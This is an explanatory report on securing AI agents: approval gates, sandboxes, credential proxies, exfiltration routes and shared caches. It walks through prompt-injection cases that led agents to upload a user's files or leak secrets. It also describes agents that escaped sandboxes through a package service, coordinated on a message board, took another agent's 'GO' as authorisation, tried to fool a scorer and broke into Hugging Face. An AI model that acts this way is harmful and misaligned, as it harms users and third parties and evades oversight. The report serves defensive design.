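The last reduction, from 30.8% to 7.7%, comes from the sandbox. The gate missed some attacks because Windows accepts many spellings of the same path, including old-style short names and links between folders, and because a Python program can delete a file without using any of the commands that the rules mention. A sandbox has an advantage against these attacks because it acts when the program tries to change the file, whatever the command looked like. The result for a gate without a sandbox would probably be closer to 30.8%.

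The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate permitted changes in the workspace and the temporary folder, but the sandbox permitted them only in the session's working folder. Jing first counted 11 refusals among the 54 tasks, then found that five resulted from an error in the benchmark, which had treated reading a file as writing one. The other six make up the 11.1%. A designer could probably avoid some of these refusals by having the gate and the sandbox permit changes in the same folders.

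The last row needs some caution because Jing calculated its cases from a model of how the sandbox behaves instead of running them all. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6%) had an effect. The similarity to the calculated 7.7% doesn't confirm the model, because the model had predicted that five of the 94 would have an effect, and none of those was among the five that did. Three of the five that had an effect deleted files inside the workspace, and leftover test files spoiled the result of a fourth. The fifth was a true escape that deleted a file on a different drive without any error message.

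The evidence that the sandbox matters is stronger. Jing ran 88 commands with and without the sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 that ran without it, and no command ran only with the sandbox.

The paper's headline figure covers only disguised dangerous actions, but the 23.0% for openly dangerous ones deserves more attention than it gets there. Jing's rates count a request for human approval as permission, on the assumption that a hijacked agent might approve its own request. They are therefore closer to a worst case than to what would happen if an attentive person reviewed each request.

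That assumption matters even more for Jing's comparison with prompts. Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and 94.7% of disguised attacks were counted as successful. But an attack counted as successful even if the model followed the instruction and asked for approval. In Jing's later tests on 99 cases that the models should have refused, they chose to execute 4.0%, 24.2% or 52.5% at once, depending on the model. (Jing reached the models through an outside service and couldn't confirm which ones answered.) These rates are far below 94.7%, but still too high for a security boundary. The models were also inconsistent in the first study, where they gave the same answer five times in a row in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases.

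One person designed the system, the rules and the cases, and tested them on one computer. Jing also excluded side channels, compromised software suppliers and groups of agents that work together. Most of the attacks are attempts to destroy or change something on the machine, so the study provides little evidence of how often a gate would stop an agent from leaking a secret.

### Why an approval must cover exact bytes and work once

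Suppose the coding agent asks to run a script that deletes old test files. The gate reads the script and approves it. The agent then replaces the script's contents with commands that delete the company's backups, and the executor runs the altered file, which still has the approved name.

Jing's first version was open to this attack because the approval covered the request to run the script but not what the script contained. In a test with seven ways of tampering, two deleted a decoy file. The repair uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes. If the gate approved bytes b and the executor is about to run bytes b′, the executor proceeds only if

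H(b′) = H(b), and nobody has used this approval before.

After the repair, none of the seven worked. On the 31 benchmark cases that tamper with an action or its approval, checking each file raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The second condition stops replay, in which an agent presents the same approval more than once. Without it, an agent with approval for one payment could make the executor pay ten times. One version of Jing's system allowed approvals to be reused and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. After Jing made approvals single-use, it blocked all of them. The executor has to record the use itself, because if another program did so afterwards, a crash between the action and the recording would leave the approval valid.

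Jing's design review did not find either flaw, but the tests found both. The reusable approval at first looked like a normal pass because the gate's original decision was correct. The problem appeared only when the approval was tried a second time.

An agent may still be able to change the script in the short time between the final check and the moment it runs. *Conflux*, a more theoretical design described below, requires the check and the action to happen as one uninterruptible step. An executor can get close to this by copying the script to a place the agent can't write to, checking the copy, and running that copy. The hash still doesn't cover other files that the script loads.

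The same rule should apply when a person reviews the coding agent's fix. If the agent can change a pull request after the developer approves it, the approval has to expire or apply only to the version she saw.

### What a gate can't know

A gate can evaluate only what its designer has given it a way to represent. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) moved the gate to Linux and gave it better information. A separate program first works out which operation a command performs, which files it affects after following any links, and which program it runs. The gate uses this information to make its decision instead of searching the command's text.

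In a test of 65 scripts, the gate stopped all 25 that had changed protected files without it, against the policy, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. Jing also wrote the gate's policy as a profile for AppArmor, an access-control system built into Linux, but eight of the 25 scripts still changed protected files. An AppArmor profile that lets a program write to a folder can't easily stop that program from destroying the folder's contents.

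But Jing's gate covers only files. A command that sends the company's private code to a web server may change no files, so a network filter has to handle it. The gate also checks each statement in a script separately, so it doesn't connect a statement that changes where the shell looks for programs with a later one that runs what appears to be Git but is now a program the agent wrote.

Some of the gate's mistakes were simpler. At one point, a command with broken syntax produced an empty list of files, so the gate found no violations. Jing also tried relaxing a rule that sent every action without a target file to a person for review, because it seemed too strict for commands that only print text. A command that deletes a whole folder then got through because a stray space in the folder's name had stopped the gate from recognising the target. The original rule had been catching such errors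 by accident.

In an audit of 216 cases from the Windows benchmark, the Linux gate allowed 30 actions that the original policy would have blocked. Jing attributes 20 of these to errors in translating the cases and 10 to real differences between the two systems. For instance, the Windows policy protected certain folders by name, wherever they were, and the Linux gate had no equivalent rule. Jing had predicted that the audit would find no such cases.

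Even a gate that interpreted every command correctly couldn't determine on whose behalf the agent was acting. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that text alone can't settle this. The proof compares two runs in which the user makes the same request and the model reads a document with the same words, but a colleague wrote the document in one run and an attacker wrote it in the other. A defence that uses only the text must treat both runs the same way, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the colleague's. To do better, a gate needs a record of who wrote what.

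*Conflux* uses such a record for a strict rule. Let X be everyone whose information influenced an action, and let P(u, a) mean that person u may perform action a under the organisation's existing permissions. Then

permitted(X) = {a : P(u, a) for every u in X}.

Reading another person's text can therefore only reduce what the agent may do. A planted instruction to delete a repository fails because its author isn't allowed to delete it, so the gate doesn't need to recognise the text as an attack.

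For the coding agent, this rule is too strict. The customer who reported the bug isn't allowed to change the company's code, so once the agent has read the report, the gate would block any fix it tried to submit, including a correct one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the work so that the agent finishes sensitive actions before it reads outside text, or reads that text in a separate branch. They acknowledge that this fails when a sensitive action depends on outside text, as fixing a reported bug does. The company would have to let someone vouch for the report or accept a weaker rule.

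The rule is too lenient for GitLost. Anyone may comment on a public issue, so everyone who influenced the comment had permission to post it. The rule covers who may perform an action, not what the action reveals, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say their theorem doesn't cover exfiltration. *Conflux* has separate checks for who may read and receive information, which would have to catch the leak.

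The theorem also depends on complete records. If a trusted employee copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only her as the author, it no longer takes the attacker's lack of permission into account. The evidence for *Conflux* so far is mainly proofs and checks on small formal models. Its AgentDojo runs only read data, so they don't show whether it blocks harmful actions in practice.

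### When agents approve each other's requests

Another agent may be an unreliable gate, although a model can judge matters that fixed rules can't. In an analysis quoted by Jing, the company Kovrr argues that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". The coding agent could ask a review agent to approve its pull request, and the review agent might run the same model, read the same planted sentence and agree.

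Suppose an attack fools each agent 5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, it would fool both in 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05). If the same wording always fools both or neither, the rate stays at 5% and the second agent adds no protection. Real systems probably fall in between, but Jing's study doesn't measure where, because it leaves out agents that collude.

GitHub's detection agent is exposed to this problem. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, though with different instructions, and it reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Workflow authors can add conventional security scanners to the same job, and these are less likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

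The arrangement is reasonably safe because the detection agent can only stop a workflow. If it wrongly approves a request, the write job still enforces the limits on number, type and destination, so an attacker who fools both agents gains no more than he would if the detection agent didn't exist. It would be much more dangerous to let an agent's approval unlock an action that the rules would otherwise refuse, because an attacker could then gain a new power by fooling that agent.

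*Conflux* handles approvals in a similar way. A model's statement can't grant permission, and an agent that has read the attacker's text loses any permission the attacker lacks. Even if a request passes through five agents, the attacker stays on the list of people who influenced it, as long as each step records where its information came from.

If a decision needs judgement, a person whom the agent can't impersonate has to approve it. Jing's system refuses any request that expires without an answer. In one unattended run, an agent hit a sandbox restriction and asked for wider access, and the system refused because there was no one to ask. Jing didn't test what happens when someone is there, and warns that people can be persuaded too. A reviewer is less likely to be persuaded if the gate shows her the exact action and its destination, taken from the request itself, instead of the agent's explanation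 of why it is needed.

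## How data leaves through permitted destinations

Showing a reviewer the destination helps only if she can tell who will receive the data, and she often can't tell that from a host name. The coding agent's allowlist includes github.com because the fix has to go there, but anyone can open a GitHub account. An attacker could plant an instruction to push the company's private code to a repository he owns, and include a token for his own account. A domain filter would let the request through. A credential broker that swaps placeholders for real tokens probably would too, because the request already contains a working token instead of a placeholder.

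An allowlist entry names a host, but it permits every function at that host with every account there. The coding agent needs only a few of these combinations of function and account, such as pushing a branch to the company's own repository. An attack on Cowork used a combination that nobody had meant to allow, which led Anthropic to call allowlist entries grants of capability.

### The Cowork upload

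Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger found the same weakness in Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, in October 2025, before Cowork existed. Anthropic had recently allowed Claude's code sandbox to make network requests, by default only to a short list of hosts. The setting was called "Package managers only", but the first host on the list was api.anthropic.com, which serves Anthropic's API. One part of that API, the Files API, stores an uploaded file in the account whose key comes with the request.

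Rehberger put hidden instructions and a key to his own account in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes. The attack was unreliable at first because Claude often treated a key in the middle of a document as suspicious, but Rehberger found a version that worked. He reported it to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme, then said five days later that such reports were in scope and that it had closed this one by mistake.

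Cowork came out in January 2026 with the same host on its list. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed the attack working there. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document from the internet that poses as a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. The document also contains instructions in white one-point type and the attacker's key. When the user asks Cowork to analyse her files using the skill, Claude reads the hidden text and uploads the largest file it can find to the attacker's account. The attacker can then ask Claude about the file, which is a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

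Cowork never asked the user to approve anything. The virtual machine kept Claude's code away from the rest of her computer, as Anthropic designed it to, and the network proxy correctly identified an approved host. In this demonstration, PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records after reading a malicious integration guide.

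Anthropic had told users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this was unfair to people who aren't programmers. To notice this attack, the user would have had to expand the command Claude was running and recognise that the key in it wasn't hers.

According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic first responded by acknowledging the risk and updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. The later fix, the proxy described earlier, restricts requests instead. It accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, which is a less obvious way for data to leave. In his October post, Rehberger had suggested tying the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

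### Why Anthropic's servers couldn't make the check

During the attack, Anthropic's servers received a well-formed upload with a valid key, just as they would have if the attacker had uploaded a file of his own from his own computer. The upload was a theft only because it came from a virtual machine working for someone other than the attacker, and the request contained no information about that.

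The servers can't reliably infer the origin from the internet address, because a user may run other programs on the same computer with other keys, and a whole office may share one address. A proxy next to the virtual machine serves a known session, so it only has to compare two tokens.

The same problem arises with the attacker's GitHub repository. GitHub can't detect that a push authenticated with the attacker's token came from the company's sandbox, but the company's proxy can.

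The check can happen further away if a component that the agent doesn't control attaches the origin to the request. Vercel, a hosting company that also sells sandboxes, has a firewall that can forward chosen requests to a proxy that the customer runs, with a token from Vercel that identifies the team, project and sandbox (Tuttle, 2026, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). Since the firewall runs outside the virtual machine, an agent with root access inside the machine can't forge the origin.

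### Name lookups

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numeric address on a name server. If that server doesn't have the address, it queries other servers until it reaches the one responsible for the domain. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server responsible for it. If the agent looks up a name under that domain and includes a secret in the name, the attacker receives the secret in the query, even if the sandbox never connects to anything.

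Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, executes their code in a component with a "Sandbox" mode, which Amazon advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that the mode still allowed public domain name (DNS) lookups, and used them to send commands in and bring files out. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit could read every storage bucket and stored secret in the customer's account, so an agent with that role could leak a lot of data.

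BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and Amazon reproduced it three days later. Amazon deployed a fix on 1 November, then withdrew it. In December it decided to change the documentation instead, and it later explained that sandboxes needed lookups to reach its storage service. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026), published on 7 April by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same problem. Amazon fixed it on 15 April, more than seven months after BeyondTrust's report and about a month after the findings became public.

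In the meantime, Amazon had recommended a different mode, where customers manage the network themselves. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports that this mode also leaked lookups after Unit 42's disclosure. BeyondTrust's instructions for the mode include a separate firewall for lookups, so switching modes without adding one was probably never enough.

DNS lookups are one of the easier routes to close. The proxy can do all the lookups, as in simedw's design, or a filter can apply the domain allowlist to lookups as well as connections, as Vercel's firewall does.

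### Images and links in the agent's answer

An agent's answer has to reach its user, and the program that displays it, usually a browser or chat app, has its own internet connection. If the answer includes an image, that program fetches the image from whatever address the model wrote, and the address can contain a secret. A link works the same way once the user clicks it. Only the answer leaves the sandbox, so the sandbox's network filter has no suspicious connection to block.

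The earliest attack in Willison's list of leaky products dates from April 2023. A user pasted text containing hidden instructions into ChatGPT, which made it add an image whose address contained data from the conversation. Embrace The Red treats links as the more usual route for such attacks and uploads through an approved interface as new.

The display program can refuse to load images from hosts that its maker hasn't approved, though this also blocks some legitimate images. The approved hosts form another allowlist, and if one of them lets customers see its request logs, an attacker can become a customer and read the leaked data there.

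### Posts from the right account

In the Cowork attack, the data went to the wrong account. In GitLost, the agent posted a private file as a public comment, using a tool and permission the company had given it. A check like Cowork's would have allowed the comment because the agent used the right credential.

A credential broker doesn't prevent this either, because it adds the credential to whatever request the agent wrote. A pull request that contains the bug fix can also contain a customer's billing details or a file from another project. The broker removes the credential from K(sandbox) but opens a path to the outside for the other items in it.

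To stop such a leak, a filter would have to determine who can read the data at its destination. Each time the agent posts to GitHub, the filter could check whether the repository is public. But a private repository can be made public later, and all its old comments then become readable too.

### Flaws in the filter

A filter can also fail to enforce its list. For ordinary traffic to approved hosts, Vercel's firewall checks the host name at the start of the encrypted connection and lets the connection through without decrypting it. In August 2026, Tuttle listed several ways around filters in general, including a trusted package service that relays data elsewhere. A week later, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total to break its sandbox. The contest, which ended on 1 September, explicitly included ways of getting data past the firewall.

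*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a way past the sandbox's firewall that the security startup AIR published on 12 October. An agent sends an approved server a specially made digital certificate. While checking the certificate, that server sends the attacker's server a request that carries the stolen data. The sandbox never contacts the attacker's server directly, so its firewall detects only a connection to an approved server.

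AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately respond to her request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but couldn't rule it out.

Smalley calls this a flaw in the filter, but part of the problem is in approved servers that Vercel doesn't run, which may be why it is hard to patch. Decrypting all traffic would probably close the route, because the agent's connection would then end at Vercel's proxy and the certificate would never reach the approved server. But Vercel could then read everything its customers' sandboxes send, and programs that reject the proxy's certificate would stop working.

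Other filter flaws have been simple programming mistakes. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes one in an open-source tool that Anthropic publishes for confining agents. If a user listed no allowed domains, which looked like the strictest setting, the tool didn't properly enforce the network restriction and could leave the network open. Anthropic has fixed this.

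A flaw in Docker's sandboxes could let an agent add-on that a developer had approved once send her real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that later updates to the add-on could redirect the keys to a new server. Similarly, an agent can alter a script after a gate has approved it. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

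Approved services can have security flaws. GitLab (2026) discusses an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached the internet through a vulnerable package proxy on its allowlist, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### How long a leak takes

An administrator who can't close every route can still try to make the remaining ones slow. The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can reliably carry information. If a secret contains S bits and the channel has capacity C, leaking the secret takes at least

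t = S / C.

A random 40-character token made of letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each character, so S = 40 × log₂ 62 ≈ 238 bits. At one bit per second, it leaks in about four minutes. A 10-megabyte repository contains 80 million bits and would take about two and a half years at the same rate.

An agent could leak one bit per second by choosing whether to make a permitted request each second, if the attacker can observe whether the request was made. The routes described above carry far more data per second.

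| Route | Bits each time | To leak the token | To leak the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or not making a request | 1 | 238 signals | 80 million signals |
| Choosing one of 1,024 permitted pages | 10 | 24 requests | 8 million requests |
| Name lookup with 60 encoded characters | 360 | 1 lookup | about 222,000 lookups |
| File upload of 30 megabytes | 240 million | 1 upload | 1 upload |

(The 60 characters are the most that BeyondTrust put into one part of a name. Its encoding stores six bits in each.)

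If an administrator limits the agent to 100 lookups an hour, the repository would take about three months to leak, which gives her a good chance of noticing. But the first lookup would be enough to leak the token.

To protect the token for a year, she would have to keep the agent's combined output through all channels below one bit every 37 hours. A coding agent that submits one fix a day exceeds that through its choice of words alone. Short-lived credentials make the limit easier to meet, since an attacker has to receive a token before it expires. A one-hour lifetime raises the limit to about one bit every 15 seconds, but a useful coding agent would exceed that too.

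Rate limits therefore protect bulk data but not credentials. Even for bulk data, two and a half years is an overestimate, because source code compresses well and a thief may want only one file. A 10-kilobyte file with the company's pricing formula would take about 22 hours at one bit per second. A rate limit still forces the attacker to choose what to take and wait for it. But no limit that lets the agent work is slow enough to protect credentials, which is a strong reason to keep them out of the sandbox altogether instead of relying on the controls around it.

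### What the countermeasures cost

Tying requests to an account, as Anthropic did for Cowork, stops uploads to strangers' accounts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and find the account identifier, which differs by service. The identifier is the API key for Anthropic, the bucket name for Amazon's storage, and the owner's name in the address for GitHub. The check also blocks some legitimate work. If a Cowork user asks Claude to test a program that calls Anthropic's API with her own key, the proxy will presumably reject that key.

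Some credential brokers tie requests to an account as a side effect. Docker's proxy, for instance, would replace the attacker's GitHub token with the developer's. The push to the attacker's repository would then normally fail, because the developer can't write to it. But the agent could still leak data by commenting on the attacker's public issues, which the developer's account has permission to do.

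Rules on methods and paths remove more of the unwanted pairs. Vercel's firewall can match a request's host, path, method, query and headers, and it decrypts traffic only for hosts that need this matching. A customer could let generated code submit results to one address but not read anything else from the same service. The main drawback is that somebody has to learn which requests each tool makes and update the rules when the service changes. Customers also have to choose to set up these restrictions, because Vercel gives sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default.

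A fixed response format limits what a permitted request can contain. Suppose an agent that sorts bug reports can only attach one of 16 labels to each report. Each label carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a hijacked agent needs 60 reports to leak the 238-bit token to someone who can see the labels. An attacker who can file bug reports can file 60, so the company also has to limit the number of times the agent runs. An agent that sorts or counts things loses little by using a fixed format, but a coding agent has to write free text.

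Formats can also carry more information than they appear to. An earlier suggestion for the running example was to move the storage tests into a separate program that holds the cloud key and reports only which tests passed. If the agent can write those tests, it can make each one pass or fail according to one bit of the key, and 238 results give it the whole token from the calculation above. The company would have to run only tests its own developers had written and prevent the code under test, which the agent wrote, from reading the key.

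Content inspection searches outgoing data for secrets. Vercel's customers can do this in their own proxy, which can also remove sensitive fields before a request goes out. Inspection works well against accidents, such as an agent pasting a key into a comment, but badly against an attacker who has the agent encode the data first, as the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise did. A filter can't distinguish encrypted data from other random-looking files, so it has to block them all or let them all through. Inspection also delays requests, sometimes blocks harmless ones, and adds another component that can read everything.

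In Claude Code and Cowork, a proxy can also check what a tool returns before the model reads it, and a small, fast model can do the checking. Anthropic accepts the extra delay because a leak wouldn't show up in the log afterwards. The check makes a hijacking less likely, but it doesn't reduce what a hijacked agent can send.

For the coding agent, a path rule that allows only the company's own repository probably gives the most protection for the effort. It blocks the push to the attacker's repository whichever token the agent uses, and the company has to maintain it for only one service. The agent can still put private data in the pull request. If the repository is private, only people with access to it can read that data until someone merges the change and the code goes into production.

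## How shared services and files reconnect separated components

When someone merges the agent's change, data moves from the sandbox to the production servers by a route the company knows about. Separated components can also exchange data through shared resources that system diagrams don't show as connections, such as a package cache used by two jobs, a folder used by two programs, or notes an agent saves for its next session. Each component may satisfy the separation rule and still get the secrets or network access it lacks through a shared resource.

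### Two safe jobs and one cache

Suppose the company in the running example adds a second agent, which sorts new bug reports. It reads whatever customers write, so the company gives it no valuable secrets. Every night a release job, a script with no model in it, builds the product and publishes it with the company's publishing key. To save time, the agent and the release job share a cache of downloaded libraries.

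| Component | K (secrets) | N (direct routes out) | U (untrusted input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent | nothing valuable | the web | bug reports |
| Release job | publishing key | the web | none intended |
| Shared cache | none | none | anything either job stores |

The separation rule seems to let the sorting agent and the release job share a cache, because no agent controls the release job. But if a planted sentence hijacks the sorting agent, the agent can put an altered library in the cache. That night the release job loads the library and runs it with access to the publishing key. The attacker's code then has a secret and the network access to send it out, although nobody changed the release job's settings.

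A designer can find such cases by working out how far the agent's control could spread. Let A₀ be the components that run a model or code that a model wrote. Then

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {d : d runs code or follows instructions that some c in Aₖ could have written}.

The set stops growing after a few steps, and the separation rule should apply to everything in it. Here A₀ contains only the sorting agent, and A₁ adds the release job, which breaks the rule.

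Secrets can travel through the cache too. If the coding agent saves some of the private code there, the sorting agent can read it and post it on the web.

### How OpenAI's agents got out through a package service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection when the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the escape to a package service that the sandboxes shared.

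OpenAI runs its agents in separate containers during training and testing. Many tasks require installing software, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a JFrog program that downloads packages from public registries and stores copies. This let the containers install packages without an internet connection, though Artifactory itself needed one. Many of the containers logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

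| Component | K (secrets) | N (direct routes out) | U (untrusted input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's sandbox | the shared credential | none | files that other agents left in Artifactory |
| Artifactory | its own administrator keys | the internet | files and requests from every sandbox |
| Hugging Face's data servers | production credentials | the internet | datasets that users upload |

The agents first reached one another through Artifactory. On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files from Google Drive, which it couldn't access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but in the process it wrote a file to the service. Four days later another agent, which also lacked a file, left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so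 they didn't need a security flaw.

On 26 May, agents found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through Artifactory. Artifactory then worked like the fetcher in the split coding agent, though nobody had intended it to fetch arbitrary pages. Some agents also reached the internet that day through a separate web cache that OpenAI provided for certain tasks.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reduced safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The models refused fewer dangerous requests than usual and ran without the filters, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

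Once online, the agents could collect secrets that OpenAI had never given them. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They passed commands to the servers through a public Hugging Face dataset, which became another shared store. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that anyone tampered with its public models or datasets.

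#### What the agents did with a message board

Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. A store that n agents can all read and write to creates n(n − 1) one-way paths between them. For 1,200 agents, that is about 1.4 million paths, none of which OpenAI had intended.

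The board made each agent's discoveries available to all the others. An agent that would never have found a Hugging Face credential could copy one from a message, and an agent about to run out of budget could test something risky and post the result for the others. Wijk and colleagues think sharing discoveries let the agents reach several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

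Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. One agent had prepared to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its task didn't authorise this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no more authority than the first. Some agents declined to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined quickly.

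In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The route out was the same under either explanation.

#### Signals that OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
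|---|---|---|
| 26 May | reached the internet through Artifactory | around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | gained administrator rights over Artifactory | responders traced a scan of the internal network to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | overloaded Artifactory until it failed | responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
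| 8 July | got out again and set up a new board | nothing reported |
| 10–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | nothing reported |
| 19–21 July | took over an OpenAI research cluster | an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, find the link to Hugging Face and disclose it |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Even after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it only to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned the truth on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

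In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new containers, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and limited the requests agents could make. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through another flaw. They also rebuilt the message board by writing messages in the names of folders, which Artifactory still let them create without logging in.

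JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. Fast repairs help, but in this case the agents found the next flaw in about the same time. Artifactory still had internet access and still stored what the agents sent it. JFrog's other lesson, to assume that agents will find and use every resource they can reach, seems more useful for designers.

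#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, except for a cached service that some tasks need. These workloads must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the cluster around it. OpenAI also aims to prevent any workload or service from changing its own network limits. The goal is that breaking into a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

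OpenAI has also expanded monitoring of the models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Ordinary users of coding agents face less risk than this incident might suggest. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI also found that its production system prompt and harness can reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, though those seven might not have got as far without the others' help.

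The evidence has some gaps. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although that model had taken part in the attack. Their investigation also did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed signals comes from OpenAI itself.

### The issue bot that led to Cline's publishing keys

The example of the sorting agent and the release job closely resembles a weakness in Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs. In December 2025, Cline's developers added a Claude-based agent that examined new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

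*Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that the only secret directly exposed to the bot was a key for Anthropic's API, while the tokens for publishing Cline belonged to a separate nightly job. But both jobs ran on GitHub Actions, where every job on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its author never set up caching. The nightly job loaded libraries from that cache. An attacker could therefore write an instruction in an issue's title that made the bot replace one of those libraries, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

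In *Clinejection*, Willison (2026) attributes the link to both jobs storing their libraries under the same cache key, a name that identifies the stored files. But different keys wouldn't have separated the jobs, because any job can write under any key. GitHub offers some protection by preventing jobs from overwriting existing entries, but it deletes old entries when the cache gets too big. In November 2025 it began deleting them immediately instead of once a day, which made it much easier to replace Cline's libraries.

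The tokens for nightly releases gave the same publishing access as those for full releases, though they looked less dangerous. Two of the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher instead of a particular product, and the same publisher released both versions of Cline. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

adnanthekhan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the bot that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials. However, it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the one that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent platform. It stayed available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline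 described OpenClaw as harmless, but the same token could have delivered malware.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the researcher tested the attack only on a copy of the repository, and that someone else carried it out on the real one. Odd failures in Cline's nightly job suggest that this person altered the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before the details were public. The researcher considers the bot the most obvious way in but isn't certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) strengthens the case that the bot was the way in by tracing the attack to a particular issue with a prompt injection in its title. The cache connection is well established, though some doubt remains about how the thief used it.

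### Project files that other programs run

On a developer's computer, the agent often shares the project folder with the editor and other tools. Those tools usually run outside a sandbox, even when the agent is inside one, and they act on the files as well as display them.

A Python project can include its own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. In Cursor, a sandboxed agent could replace that interpreter with its own program. When an extension outside the sandbox searched the project for interpreters, it would run the agent's program with the developer's access, which often includes keys for other machines and cloud accounts. The agent would not have broken the sandbox's rules, because they allowed it to edit the project.

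This was one of seven findings in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July for the security company Pillar Security. Five of the seven involve a shared file or service.

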